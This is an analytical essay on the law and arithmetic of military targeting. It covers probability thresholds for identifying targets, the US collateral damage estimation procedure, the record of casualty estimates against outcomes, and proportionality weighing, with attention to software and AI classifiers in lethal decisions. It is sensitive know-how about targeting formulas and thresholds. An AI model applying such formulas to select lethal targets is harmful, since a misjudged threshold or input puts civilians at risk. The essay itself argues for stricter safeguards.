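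All of these policies allow exceptions, and none gives "near certainty" a percentage. Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* describes a strike in Somalia under that standard that reportedly caused a casualty nobody had anticipated. Near certainty allows for occasional mistakes, so one such case does not discredit the standard, but without a percentage nobody can say how many mistakes would be too many.

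### Putting percentages on the words

Researchers have asked judges and intelligence officers what probabilities they attach to words like these. In *Burdens of Proof*, a 1982 survey by the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff, American federal judges on average put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at about 90%, "clear and convincing evidence" at about 75%, "probable cause" (which police need for an arrest) at about 45% and "reasonable suspicion" (which they need for a brief stop) at about 30%.

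Individual answers varied widely around the averages, from 10% to 90% for probable cause. For *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein asked his colleagues on a federal court in New York to put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard they all applied in criminal cases. Their figures ranged from 76% to 95%, and one judge declined to give any.

Intelligence agencies have also had trouble with words that express probability. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent of the CIA recalled a 1951 estimate that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. In a later experiment, 23 NATO officers broadly agreed on what "better than even" meant but disagreed widely on most other expressions.

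American agencies now assign probability ranges to such words. Intelligence Community Directive 203 defines "likely" as 55 to 80%, "very likely" as 80 to 95% and "almost certain" as 95 to 99%. This reduces confusion about what the words mean, but analysts can still disagree about the facts. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, one senior officer reportedly put the chance that he was there at 95%. Most of the others said about 80%, and a few said 40% or less.

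Just Security suggests that "reasonable certainty" can mean anything from clear and convincing evidence to something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The federal judges' averages put that range at roughly 75 to 90%. A developer could start there, but the judges gave these figures in a questionnaire, and one who wrote down 90% may well convict at 80% or acquit at 95% in an actual case.

### Corn's tiers of evidence

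Corn models his proposal on the American law of police searches but does not suggest that police law should govern the battlefield. The amount of information required rises with the risk of attacking the wrong target and the harm that would result. The kind of target and the setting determine which tier of evidence applies.

| Target | Corn's standard | What federal judges thought it meant |
|---|---|---|
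| Enemy soldiers and military equipment | Reasonable suspicion | about 30% |
| Objects normally in civilian use | Probable cause | about 45% |
| Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | Preponderance (more likely than not) | a little over 50% |
| Unconventional targets away from active fighting | Clear and convincing | about 75% |

The tiers are easy to teach, and an auditor can check which one a commander applied. They also fit how armies fight, since a battery returning fire at a radar-located gun in a conventional battle cannot investigate its target as thoroughly as a drone crew that has followed one man for a month.

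Taken literally, though, the percentages could lead to attacks that go against the presumption in article 52(3), since a house with a 45% chance of being a weapons store is more likely to be an ordinary home. The comparison is rough because Corn borrows the standards without the judges' numbers, but a programmer who looked up "probable cause" would find those numbers.

It can also be unclear which tier applies. A tank falls in the lowest tier and a pickup truck in the second, but the system may be unable to tell whether a blurred shape is a military truck or a civilian one. If it picks the tier from its best guess, mistaking a civilian truck for a military one also lowers the certainty required, which makes the mistake harder to catch. It would be safer to choose the tier from undisputed features, such as a column of tanks around the vehicle, and to use the stricter tier when those are missing.

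### Haque's floor

Adil Haque, a law professor who also works on the ethics of war, starts from a minimum that applies to every attack on a person. The attacker must reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his 2017 book *Law and Morality at War*, that belief needs decisive evidence, in two senses:

- The evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected.
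- The evidence must be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming any belief at all, as opposed to suspending judgment.

The second condition accounts for the amount of evidence, which a probability alone cannot do. Suppose the only information about a man is one anonymous message calling him a fighter. No evidence points the other way, so the balance favours attack, but one message is too little evidence. A system could output 70% both in this case and in a case with forty independent observations, but Haque would treat the two differently.

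Above the floor, the required certainty depends on what is at stake. Haque imagines a soldier who sees three armed men:

- If they pose no immediate threat to anyone, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents, which is the highest of three levels.
- If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, it is enough to be "reasonably confident" of that.
- If they seem about to attack a much larger number, a "reasonable belief" will do.

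A reasonable belief might justify attacking a suspected insurgent leader when there is no way to learn more in time, while attacking a suspected clerk in the same group might require near certainty. On Haque's account, the standard rises steeply as the target's value falls, because killing an innocent person is worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill an innocent person. Many moral philosophers accept a moral difference between killing and letting die but disagree about how large it is.

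### A threshold from Schmitt and Schauss

Schmitt and Schauss think Corn's tiers and Haque's moral principle both fit existing law less well than a direct balance between military necessity and humanity. The more valuable the target, they argue, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express this as an inequality:

V(DE) · P(DE) > V(UH) · P(UH)

- V(DE) is the value of the desired effect. Destroying a command post is worth less if the enemy has a backup.
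- P(DE) is the probability of achieving that effect.
- V(UH) is the value placed on the unintended harm if the target turns out to be a civilian or a civilian object.
- P(UH) is the probability of that harm.

They then break down the two probabilities:

P(DE) = P(TI) · P(KD) · N(KD)

P(UH) = P(TM) · P(KD)

P(TI) is the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, and P(TM) is the probability that the target is protected. P(KD) is the probability that the weapon kills or damages what it hits. N(KD) is the nexus, or link, between that loss and the desired effect. For example, killing a leader may do little to disrupt a group with a capable deputy ready.

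Schmitt and Schauss decline to name a threshold and warn against applying their formulas mechanically. Still, the inequality implies one. Write *p* for the probability of correct identification, so that the probability of a mistake is 1 − *p*. Write *V* for the value of the effect, *N* for the nexus, *H* for the harm of a mistake and *K* for the chance that the weapon works. The condition becomes:

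*p* · *K* · *N* · *V* > (1 − *p*) · *K* · *H*

If the weapon is equally likely to work on a fighter and on a civilian, *K* cancels:

*p* · *V* · *N* > (1 − *p*) · *H*

Adding *p* · *H* to both sides gives *p* · (*H* + *V* · *N*) > *H*, so the threshold is:

***p\* = H / (H + V · N)***

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *V* · *N*, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to a life. If a low-ranking fighter's death would achieve so little that *H*, the harm of a mistake, is four times *V* · *N*, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. For a commander whose death would halt an offensive, with *V* · *N* at four times *H*, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

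The nexus can matter as much as the value. Suppose *V* equals *H*. If killing the leader is strongly linked to disrupting the group (*N* = 0.8), the threshold is about 56%. If a deputy would soon take over (*N* = 0.2), it is about 83%. Estimating the leader's importance without considering the deputy would therefore set the threshold far too low.

*K* may not cancel for buildings. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of an attacker mistaking a civilian structure for a hardened military one. If a bomb has a 50% chance of destroying a bunker but is certain to destroy a house, and *H* and *V* · *N* are equal, the threshold rises from 50% to 67%, because the bomb is twice as likely to destroy a house hit by mistake as a bunker hit correctly.

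### Why the threshold needs a floor

If an armed force attacked 100 supposed commanders, each with a 20% chance of being a lawful target, it could expect to kill about 20 commanders and 80 civilians. The formula gives each commander the same weight as four civilians, so the expected gain equals the expected loss.

This is hard to reconcile with the presumption of civilian status. Article 50(1) has no exception for valuable targets, and a person who is probably a civilian is a clear case of doubt. Even the lenient American test would rule the attack out, because an officer who accepts an estimate of 20% does not have an "honest and genuine belief" that the man is a military objective. Schmitt and Schauss agree that nobody may attack on speculation, but that does not solve the problem, because a carefully measured 20% is not speculation.

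Proponents of a variable threshold argue mainly by analogy with proportionality. The law already lets a commander cause more civilian deaths for a larger military advantage, so they reason that it could also allow a higher risk of misidentification. But proportionality applies only once the target is lawful, which is what the doubt rule decides. Some official guidance also supports a variable threshold. The Norwegian manual, as Nasu and Watts describe it, calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking, and the American manual lists military advantage among the relevant circumstances. These sources support moving the threshold only within the range where an attacker can still reasonably believe that the target is military.

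A floor also has a practical purpose, which is to limit the effect of overrating a target. Schmitt and Schauss concede that nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically, yet their formula uses that value to set the threshold. People who have spent months hunting someone tend to think that he matters. If the threshold for the low-ranking fighter is 80%, an officer who overrates his importance by a factor of four lowers it to 50%, and a factor of sixteen lowers it to 20%.

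A fixed minimum, *f*, solves this. The system calculates *p\** and uses whichever of the two is higher as the threshold. With *f* at 75%, for example, the threshold for the low-ranking fighter stays at 80%, but the threshold for the commander rises from 20% to 75%. The minimum must be above 50% to rule out attacks on people who are probably civilians. It should be well above that, since a 49% chance of killing a civilian by mistake is a substantial doubt in any ordinary sense. The formula can also reflect Haque's view if *H* is multiplied by how much worse killing is than letting die. If a spared fighter would go on to kill one innocent person, and killing is four times as bad as letting die, the threshold is 80%.

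The hardest case for a floor is an emergency. A car speeds towards a checkpoint, and the soldiers think there is a 20% chance that it carries a bomb that would kill thirty people. Holding fire would lead to six deaths on average, while firing would kill the driver. Many people would fire, but a strict floor forbids it. Armed forces usually handle such cases under separate self-defence rules, and the 2017 American policy expressly excludes unit self-defence. A system that picks targets from a list hours in advance faces no such emergency and should not use a threshold set for one. For a system that guards a checkpoint, the floor can lead to deaths that firing would have prevented, and warnings and barriers can reduce that risk but not remove it.

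### Group statistics and individual people

A floor on *p* doesn't specify what kind of evidence *p* may rest on. Suppose intelligence officers know that 90 of the 100 men in a village belong to an armed group, but not which 90. One of them steps out of a house. With no other information, the probability that he is a fighter is 90%, which is above the 75% floor even though the system has no evidence about him in particular.

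This is an extreme version of the problem with "signature strikes", in which an armed force attacks people because their behaviour or surroundings fit a pattern, even though it may not know their names. The United States carried out such strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. When the Obama administration released its 2013 guidance, The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) noted that it revealed nothing new about what intelligence a decision to kill requires. Biden's memorandum required a special exception, approved by the president, for lethal strikes on anyone other than an identified and approved individual. The 2017 policy, now back in force, does not require agencies to distinguish identified individuals from other targets in their proposals.

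The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends the use of statistics in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) by arguing that all evidence rests on generalisations, even evidence that looks individual. We trust an eyewitness, for example, because eyewitnesses are often right. If 90% of the people a video analyst identifies as fighters are fighters, attacking 100 of them kills about ten civilians, just as attacking all 100 men in a village with 90 fighters would.

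Other philosophers think the two cases differ even though the numbers are the same. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that evidence against a person should be causally connected to what they did. A video of a man firing a mortar exists because he fired it, but the share of fighters in his village has no such connection to him. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, ask whether the evidence would probably have been different if the accusation were false. If the man were a farmer, there would probably be no mortar video, but the village would still be 90% fighters. They also make an argument about incentives, which is especially strong in war. If living in the village is enough to make a man a target, he gains no safety by staying out of the fighting.

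The law tends to support the same conclusion. Under article 50(3) of the Protocol, a civilian population keeps its civilian character even when there are fighters among it, and article 50(1) refers to "a person", not a neighbourhood. A force that attacked all 100 men would also know that ten of its targets were civilians. Haque's second condition leads to a similar answer, since a headcount of the village is hardly any evidence about this particular man.

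Evidence from patterns of behaviour falls between the headcount and the video. In *"One Hell of a Killing Machine"* (2013), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller sorted the patterns, or "signatures", that the United States had reportedly used to select targets. He considered some legally adequate, such as transporting weapons for an armed group or handling explosives, and others inadequate, such as being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity. The adequate signatures describe conduct that would itself make the person a lawful target.

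Group statistics still have a proper use as a starting point. Suppose that digging beside a road at night is nine times as common among people planting bombs as among other people out there at that hour. What the digging proves depends on how common bomb-planters are to begin with:

| Share of people on the road at night who plant bombs | Probability after seeing someone dig |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
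| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |

A system that ignored the group figure in the first column would treat irrigation workers in a quiet district like insurgents on a heavily mined road, while one that relied only on that figure would attack people for where they live. The software should therefore show the group figure and the individual evidence separately, and require the individual evidence to meet its own minimum. In the village, the evidence about the man at the door would fall below that minimum despite his 90%.

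Machine learning makes the separation harder. In 2015 The Intercept published leaked slides about SKYNET, an American programme that searched Pakistani phone records for people who travelled and made calls like al-Qaeda couriers. One of its top matches was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved travelling to meet militants. The slides do not show that anyone was attacked on the basis of such a score. The data looked like individual evidence because they were about Zaidan himself, but they could not be used to tell a courier from a reporter. It is useful to compare a suspect's score with those of the civilians whose lives most resemble the suspect's, such as journalists, traders and drivers. If many of them would score just as high, the score reflects the suspect's occupation rather than whether the suspect is a fighter.

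## Estimating how many civilians would be harmed

The second question about the farmhouse was who else a strike on the truck would harm. The US armed forces answer such questions with collateral damage estimation (CDE), a stepwise procedure designed so that trained analysts with the same information reach similar results.

The most detailed public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction that the American Civil Liberties Union has published. Both it and a later released version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), have been superseded. Little is public about the current version, 3160.01E, dated 31 July 2024. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites it without listing its changes, but the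 school still teaches five levels of analysis under almost the same names as in 2015. The thresholds below come from the released versions and may have changed since.

### The five questions

The 2009 instruction reduces the procedure to five questions:

1. Can I positively identify the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects, involuntary human shields or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
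3. Could I reduce the harm with a different weapon or method and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians would the attack injure or kill?
5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

The calculation covers what is near the target, how to reduce the harm and how many people remain at risk. It assumes the target has been correctly identified and leaves the commander to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

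Next to the question on identification, the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that most collateral damage incidents resulted from misidentified targets, according to recent feedback from operations. In 2015 they kept that note but reworded the question, so that the analyst only confirms that someone else has identified the target.

Under this division of labour, the analyst counts civilians around the target, known involuntary human shields, and people inside a "dual-use" target, one that also serves civilians, such as a power station. Anyone else inside the target is presumed to be military. If someone has mistaken a family home for a headquarters, the estimate therefore includes no harm to the family.

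### Levels 1 to 4: circles around the target

At the first four levels, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilians and protected objects inside it. The area's radius is the distance at which the risk falls below a fixed threshold, plus an allowance for inaccuracy. If the area is clear, the result is "low" and the analysis normally stops. Otherwise, the result is "high" and the analyst goes to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon make the area smaller.

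| Level | What goes in | What makes it "low" | What follows "low" | What follows "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target outline, imagery, the list of protected sites, one radius for nearly all conventional weapons | An identified, authorised target with no civilian function, no chemical or environmental hazard, and nothing protected in the area | Almost any conventional weapon may be used | Level 2; dual-use targets and some hazards also need level 5 |
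| 2 | Exact aimpoints, one radius for a whole class of guided weapons | Nothing protected in the area around each aimpoint | Any guided weapon of that class | Level 3 |
| 3 | A particular warhead and how it is set to explode | The nearest protected object is at or beyond the radius | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius | Level 4, or level 5 if the weapon cannot explode underground or inside the target |
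| 4 | How nearby buildings are constructed | The nearest protected object is at or beyond a smaller radius | That warhead, set to explode underground or inside the target | Level 5 |
| 5 | Affected area, population density and a casualty factor | The estimate does not exceed the casualty cut-off value | A commander with the authority may approve | The defense secretary or president decides, unless they have delegated the decision |

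The table simplifies level 2. In 2009, analysts also compared the accuracy of unguided weapons with the size of the target, and those weapons could not receive a "low" result at that level. The 2015 version dropped the comparison.

A strike rated "low" can still be likely to harm someone. At levels 1 to 3, the threshold is a less than 10% probability of serious or lethal wounds to a person standing in the open in summer clothing. If ten people stand just outside the radius, each with an independent 9% chance of such a wound, the probability that at least one is seriously wounded or killed is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. The real risk will often be smaller, because the tables round the radii up and people further away are safer. The result would still be "low", and the analyst would not normally produce a casualty estimate.

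A slide in the Joint Staff's briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) lists casualties as "no" for levels 1 to 4. A commander who saw only that slide could mistake a small risk for no risk. Software should therefore record a "low" result with its threshold, and never convert it into an estimate of zero casualties.

Level 4 uses a threshold of less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings. The weapon explodes underground or inside the target, which absorbs most of the fragments, and the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors, where the main danger is a collapsing building. The 2009 instruction gives the threshold as less than 1% damage in one passage and as a less than 1% *probability* of damage in another. These are different quantities, since a building could have a 1% chance of losing half its structure. A programmer would have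 to find out which one the tables use.

If the analyst cannot tell how a building is constructed, the level 4 table provides an average value. That value may give too small a radius for a weak building, such as a mud-brick house. The instruction tells analysts to look hard for a reasonable match before they choose "unknown". A more cautious program would assume the weakest type of building found in the area.

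### The allowance for inaccuracy

Each radius includes two errors. Delivery error is the radius of the circle around the aimpoint in which 90% of the weapons should land. Target location error is the corresponding figure for how far the target may be from its recorded coordinates. The method combines them as a root sum of squares, as in the rough calculation for Gotovina's artillery. If the delivery error is 6 metres and the location error is 8 metres, the total is:

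√(6² + 8²) = √100 = 10 metres

Even if everything works, about one weapon in ten will land more than 10 metres from the target's true position.

The calculation assumes that the errors are random. If a faulty map shows every house in a district 8 metres too far north, every strike planned from it will be off in the same direction. This kind of allowance also does not cover an attack on the wrong house, where the coordinates may be accurate.

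### Level 5: estimating casualties

If the analyst cannot get a "low" result by restricting the weapon, or if the target is dual-use, the procedure moves to an estimate of casualties, meaning people killed or injured. For each building or open space in the hazard area, the formula is:

**casualties = (affected area ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor**

The area is in square feet and includes every floor. The density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet, taken from a regional table with separate figures for day, night and special events. The tables in the released instructions are blank. The casualty factor is either 1.0, for open spaces, dual-use targets and buildings with any part in the inner half of the radius, or 0.25, for buildings that only the outer half reaches. The analyst sums the results, adds any known involuntary human shields and the output of separate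 models for hazards such as chemical clouds, and rounds up.

Suppose the truck has driven into a village and parked near a house, a school and an open-air market. All the figures are invented:

| Place | Affected area (sq ft) | Factor | Density, day | Density, night | Casualties, day | Casualties, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, inner half | 2,400 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 6 |
| School, outer half | 1,500 | 0.25 | 20 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
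| Market | 1,000 | 1.0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | | **18** | **6** |

Even with the same bomb and buildings, the estimate is very sensitive to density. If relatives who have fled another town are sleeping in the house, its night density might be 10 instead of 2.5, which raises the night estimate from 6 to 24. On a holiday, when the school and market are closed, the day estimate drops from 18 to 3.

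The casualty factor can also change the estimate abruptly. If one corner of the school were slightly closer, inside the inner half of the radius, the school's factor would rise from 0.25 to 1.0. Its estimate would go from 7.5 to 30, and the day total from 18 to 41, although the real danger would hardly have changed. An auditor should check how close each building is to a boundary where the factor changes.

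Under the 2015 version, the analyst can report a "low" result with a time restriction if the estimate is acceptable for only part of the day. With a limit of ten casualties, the village would be reported as "night attack only". But if the relatives are in the house only to sleep, that restriction moves the strike to night, when 24 people are at risk, compared with 18 during the day.

Under the instructions, day lasts from morning twilight to the end of evening twilight when a command cannot determine local habits. The estimate for the original farmhouse strike, at dusk, would therefore use the daytime density even if the family had already come home. Better information about a particular building replaces the table. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that a refined estimate remains valid only while the force keeps observing who comes and goes.

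A single number also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The 2.4 daytime casualties in the house could mean that two or three people are usually there, or that a family gathering of twelve takes place one day in five and the house is otherwise empty. In the second case, a commander might delay the strike to find out whether the gathering is taking place. Software could show the range, for example "probably nobody, with a 20% chance of twelve", and name the observation that would show which is true that day.

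The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting the estimate as an expected "casualty count". Yet proportionality is judged by the harm the attacker expected, and this number is often the most concrete forecast available. The warning makes more sense as a reason to give the commander the assumptions along with the total, which their instruction also requires.

### What the method leaves out

The released versions exclude several causes of harm:

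- **Malfunctions and mistakes in delivery.** The method assumes that weapons work as designed and that crews do not change their tactics.
- **Passers-by.** It omits pedestrians and cars whose presence intelligence cannot predict with reasonable certainty. Analysts must still account for predictable crowds, such as rush-hour traffic or a football match.
- **Some weapons.** Tank guns and many aircraft cannon do not require a formal estimate.
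- **Secondary explosions.** The 2015 version excludes them because analysts cannot consistently predict them.

The last exclusion matters for the farmhouse because the truck may be full of rockets, which is why it is a target. In June 2015, a Dutch air strike on an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, set off the explosives inside, destroying much of the surrounding area and killing at least 70 civilians. If a system identifies a target as an ammunition store, the radius it uses should account for the ammunition exploding as well as the bomb.

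The formula also has no term for harm that spreads through damaged services. The instructions call for separate analysis of chemical releases, floods and similar hazards, but not for a count of hospital patients who die after a power cut. In the 2015 version, if the analyst cannot protect a civilian power line from the weapon's effects and nothing else is nearby, the formula finds no casualties because nobody occupies the line, and the result is "5 low". An estimate for a power station would count its civilian workers but not the people who depend on its electricity. Proportionality can cover indirect harm if it is expected, so a commander needs a second estimate of that harm from people who know the power and water networks.

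### Old pictures and quick estimates

Imagery for an estimate must be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing indicates that the area has changed. In the 2015 version, an analyst without imagery from the last 90 days must tell the commander about the additional risk.

Data that is ninety days old may be adequate for finding buildings in a quiet region, but it is far too old for estimating how many people are in them during a battle, when a village can fill with displaced families overnight. A roof looks the same from above whether two people or twenty are sleeping under it. A system should therefore track the age of each input separately, so that it might accept a month-old outline of a house but reject a day-old count of the people inside.

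The drone crew with twenty minutes to act might not get a full analysis. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a "field" estimate, which an aircrew, a forward observer or a soldier directing aircraft typically gives by voice. They call it a "degraded mode" that creates more risk, and they normally do not allow level 4 analysis in a field estimate. They also want the estimate recorded for later review. A moving target adds another problem, because the truck may be next to a different house by the time the missile arrives. One permitted solution is to draw the radius around each house along the road instead of around the truck, and to strike only when the truck will be outside every radius.

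### Comparing estimates with outcomes

Testing the method's accuracy requires a forecast of civilian harm and an independent count of the actual harm from the same strike. Outsiders rarely get both, so the available studies address slightly different questions.

The law professor Gregory McNeal reported the most favourable figures in his work on American targeting, including *Targeted Killing and Accountability* (2014). He drew on released documents, court filings and interviews. According to the military data he cites, fewer than 1% of pre-planned operations that followed the procedure caused collateral damage. When it occurred, the cause was misidentification in 70% of cases, a weapon malfunction in 22%, and a deliberate decision to accept the harm in 8%. If those figures are right, 92% of the incidents resulted from misidentification or malfunction, which the calculation does not cover.

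For *The Uncounted*, a 2017 investigation in The New York Times Magazine, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal surveyed the sites of 103 air strikes in three areas of northern Iraq that the Islamic State had held, interviewed witnesses and survivors, and checked satellite images. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, while the US-led coalition's own data implied one in 157. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, they could find no Islamic State target nearby. A spokesman for US Central Command defended the campaign as one of the most precise in military history.

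The two rates are not directly comparable. McNeal's figure covers pre-planned operations, largely in earlier wars, while Khan and Gopal looked at every strike they could find in three places that were not a random sample of Iraq. How each side counted casualties matters at least as much. A force that checks for casualties mainly from the air will miss people under rubble, and the low official count will make its forecasts look accurate.

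For her second New York Times investigation, in 2021, Khan obtained the military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria and visited about a hundred sites. The military had attributed only 4% of cases to misidentification, but at the sites she visited it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. In the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in 2016, American forces bombed what they took for staging areas and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan found that more than 120 villagers had died in houses where families had gathered at night for safety. The military's review had accepted at most 24 civilian deaths. Central Command responded that mistakes happen even with the best technology and that it tries to learn from them.

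RAND's congressionally mandated review, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022), used documents and interviews with officials, military personnel and aid groups to examine mainly how the military assesses and responds to harm after a strike. It found considerable weaknesses. The review is therefore good evidence that the feedback needed to correct the formula was unreliable, but weak evidence about the formula itself. Later that year the Pentagon published an action plan that included measures against misidentification. According to press reports, the Pentagon began cutting back the offices responsible for the plan in 2025.

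These studies suggest a simple addition to the estimate. Let *p* be the probability that the target is military, and *n* the number of people who would be harmed inside it if it is actually civilian. The expected harm from misidentification is then:

(1 − *p*) × *n*

If a building has a 0.9 probability of being a headquarters and a 0.1 probability of being a home for twenty people, the possibility of misidentification adds two expected casualties to those forecast for nearby buildings. The forecast should include this term, but including it does not justify striking a target that fails the identification threshold.

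### Allied practice and automation

American allies use much the same method. The Joint Targeting School lists schools in France, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, and one for NATO in Britain, that teach from its courseware. They may change the introductory lesson and the lesson numbers but not the method. The allies' limits on strikes can still differ. In Afghanistan, according to the Joint Staff, the rules of engagement depended on the aircraft's nationality, so a French and an American crew could get the same estimate of three casualties and only one of them might have permission to strike. A country that uses a partner's method may also depend on its information. In 2025 a Dutch commission that examined the Hawija strike criticised the Netherlands for relying too heavily on its partners.

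Software has long handled parts of the procedure. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff authorised two programs for making estimates, but kept the method simple enough to do by hand. They also encouraged commands to generate their lists of protected sites automatically. Once a command had approved the categories and the automated process, the resulting list counted as approved too. This keeps the list current, but a school with the wrong category code could be left off without anyone deciding to exclude it.

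By 2015, Oak Ridge National Laboratory was producing the population density tables, and analysts could use accredited software to work out whether one building would shield another. The current course uses a program called Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation. Students must score at least 80% on both a practical and a written exam. The course spends one hour on automation, compared with four hours in the 2009 slides. That hour comes after the exams, and students are not tested on it.

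The released instructions still rely on people to determine the most important inputs: what a building is for, whether anyone could live in it, how many people are there now, and whether the target is what the force thinks it is. If an AI system supplies any of these, the estimate should account for the probability that its answer is right. Otherwise, if an image classifier labels a building "warehouse" with 60% confidence, the estimate would use the population density of a warehouse and leave out the 40% chance that the building is an apartment block.

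## Weighing expected harm against military advantage

Suppose the best estimate is that a strike on the truck beside the farmhouse would kill one civilian and destroy six rockets. The commander cannot subtract one figure from the other, because nobody has established how many rockets a life is worth. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, meaning they share no unit of measurement. Schmitt and Schauss recount that when states negotiated the proportionality rule in the 1970s, some delegates objected on this ground, fearing that an attacker could always claim enough military advantage to override the protection of civilians.

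People can often compare things that share no unit when the difference is large, as in the manuals' example of the village and the sniper. Closer cases are harder to judge without a common unit. Daniel Reisner, a former head of international law in the Israeli military, complained that proportionality has no "exchange rate" and said, "As a lawyer, I need numbers to work with." *Collateral kids* (Provost and Wijenayake, 2024) quotes him at length.

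Testing whether a model can state the rule is much easier than testing whether it can apply it. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of military law for language models, includes a question about an attack with 15 expected civilian casualties and a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can give this answer without determining whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

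### How probability enters each side

Schmitt and Schauss hold that an attack breaks the proportionality rule when:

**Σ [V(CIV) · P(CD)] is excessive relative to V(DE) · P(DE)**

V(CIV) is the value placed on each civilian or civilian object at risk, and P(CD) is the probability of harm to that person or object. Σ means that the attacker multiplies the two for each person or object and adds up the results. V(DE) and P(DE) are the value of the desired effect and the probability of achieving it, as in the formula for identifying targets.

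At the farmhouse, four people might each have a 25% chance of being killed, which makes one expected death. Damage to the house needs its own entry, because the roof may collapse even if the family survives. For the military advantage, suppose the strike is meant to prevent a rocket attack that night. There is a 0.9 probability that this is the right truck and a 0.8 probability that the missile destroys it. Because the group has more rockets elsewhere, destroying these has only a 0.5 probability of preventing the attack. Multiplying the three gives a 0.36 probability that the strike achieves its purpose.

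The commander should therefore compare one expected death with 36% of the value of preventing the attack. Using the full value would overstate the advantage almost threefold. The prosecution in the *Gotovina* case similarly argued that a valuable target does not justify artillery fire when the shells will almost certainly miss it and hit civilian objects. Boogaard, in *Determining Excessiveness and a Plea for Tilting the Balance Towards Humanity*, goes further and treats the probability of success as a third component of the rule, beside harm and advantage. Recording that probability separately would at least let an auditor see whether an attacker had assumed success.

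Schmitt and Schauss interpret "excessive" harm as a "significant imbalance" between harm and military advantage, using a phrase from the 2009 manual on air and missile warfare. Under their interpretation, an attack does not become unlawful just because the harm slightly outweighs the advantage, and a reasonable attacker must judge when the imbalance is significant.

### Discounting unlikely harm or leaving it out

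The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, records a disagreement among its experts over whether an attacker may discount harm by its likelihood. The majority thought that an attacker who expects harm must count all of it, while one who regards it as mere speculation ignores it. A minority would let the required advantage fall as the harm becomes less likely. The 2009 manual counts harm that is "more likely than not".

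The text of the Protocol does not resolve the dispute. Its drafters replaced "create a risk of" with "expected to cause", but the official who reported on the negotiations could not explain what difference this made.

Two possible attacks offer the same military advantage. One would certainly kill five civilians. The other has a 10% chance of killing fifty and a 90% chance of killing none.

| Way of counting | Certain 5 deaths | 10% chance of 50 |
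|---|---|---|
| Discount by likelihood (Schmitt and Schauss, Tallinn minority) | 5 | 5 |
| Count in full or not at all (Tallinn majority) | 5 | 50, or 0 if 10% is mere speculation |
| Count only what is more likely than not (2009 manual) | 5 | 0 |

Schmitt and Schauss agree with the Tallinn minority. They argue that counting unlikely harm in full would rule out too many attacks, and that ignoring all harm below some probability cut-off would disregard a real risk to civilians.

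A cut-off is also technically flawed because its result depends on how someone describes the harm. Suppose 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of being killed. If the rule counts only deaths that are more likely than not, applying it to each person gives a count of zero, even though the chance that at least one person dies is over 99%. Applying it to the total gives a count of five, because the chance that at least five people die is about 56%. Discounting each death by its probability gives five under either description.

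### Five certain deaths or a chance of fifty

The two attacks kill the same number of civilians on average, but that does not settle whether a reasonable commander must treat them alike. The best argument that the commander must is that preferring one kind would not reduce the expected deaths over a whole campaign. A force that carries out 100 attacks of either kind can expect to kill 500 civilians.

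That argument assumes that each additional death is equally bad. Fifty deaths in one village might destroy it as a community, and a commander could reasonably count them as more than ten times as bad as five. The formula allows this because it does not specify how V(CIV) should grow with the number of victims. Someone else might reasonably prefer the gamble because it gives a 90% chance that nobody dies.

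A 10% chance of fifty deaths is also a less reliable estimate than five certain deaths, because if the true chance is 20%, the expected deaths double to ten. But the chance usually depends on a fact that someone could check. Suppose the 10% is the chance that a school next to the target is holding an evening class. If a drone can look through the windows first, the commander can strike when the school is empty and hold when it is full, which reduces the expected deaths from five to almost none. The duty to take feasible precautions then requires the commander to check. When five deaths are certain, the commander can reduce the harm only by changing the weapon, the time or the target. A commander who sees only an expected five deaths in both cases would not know to ask about the school.

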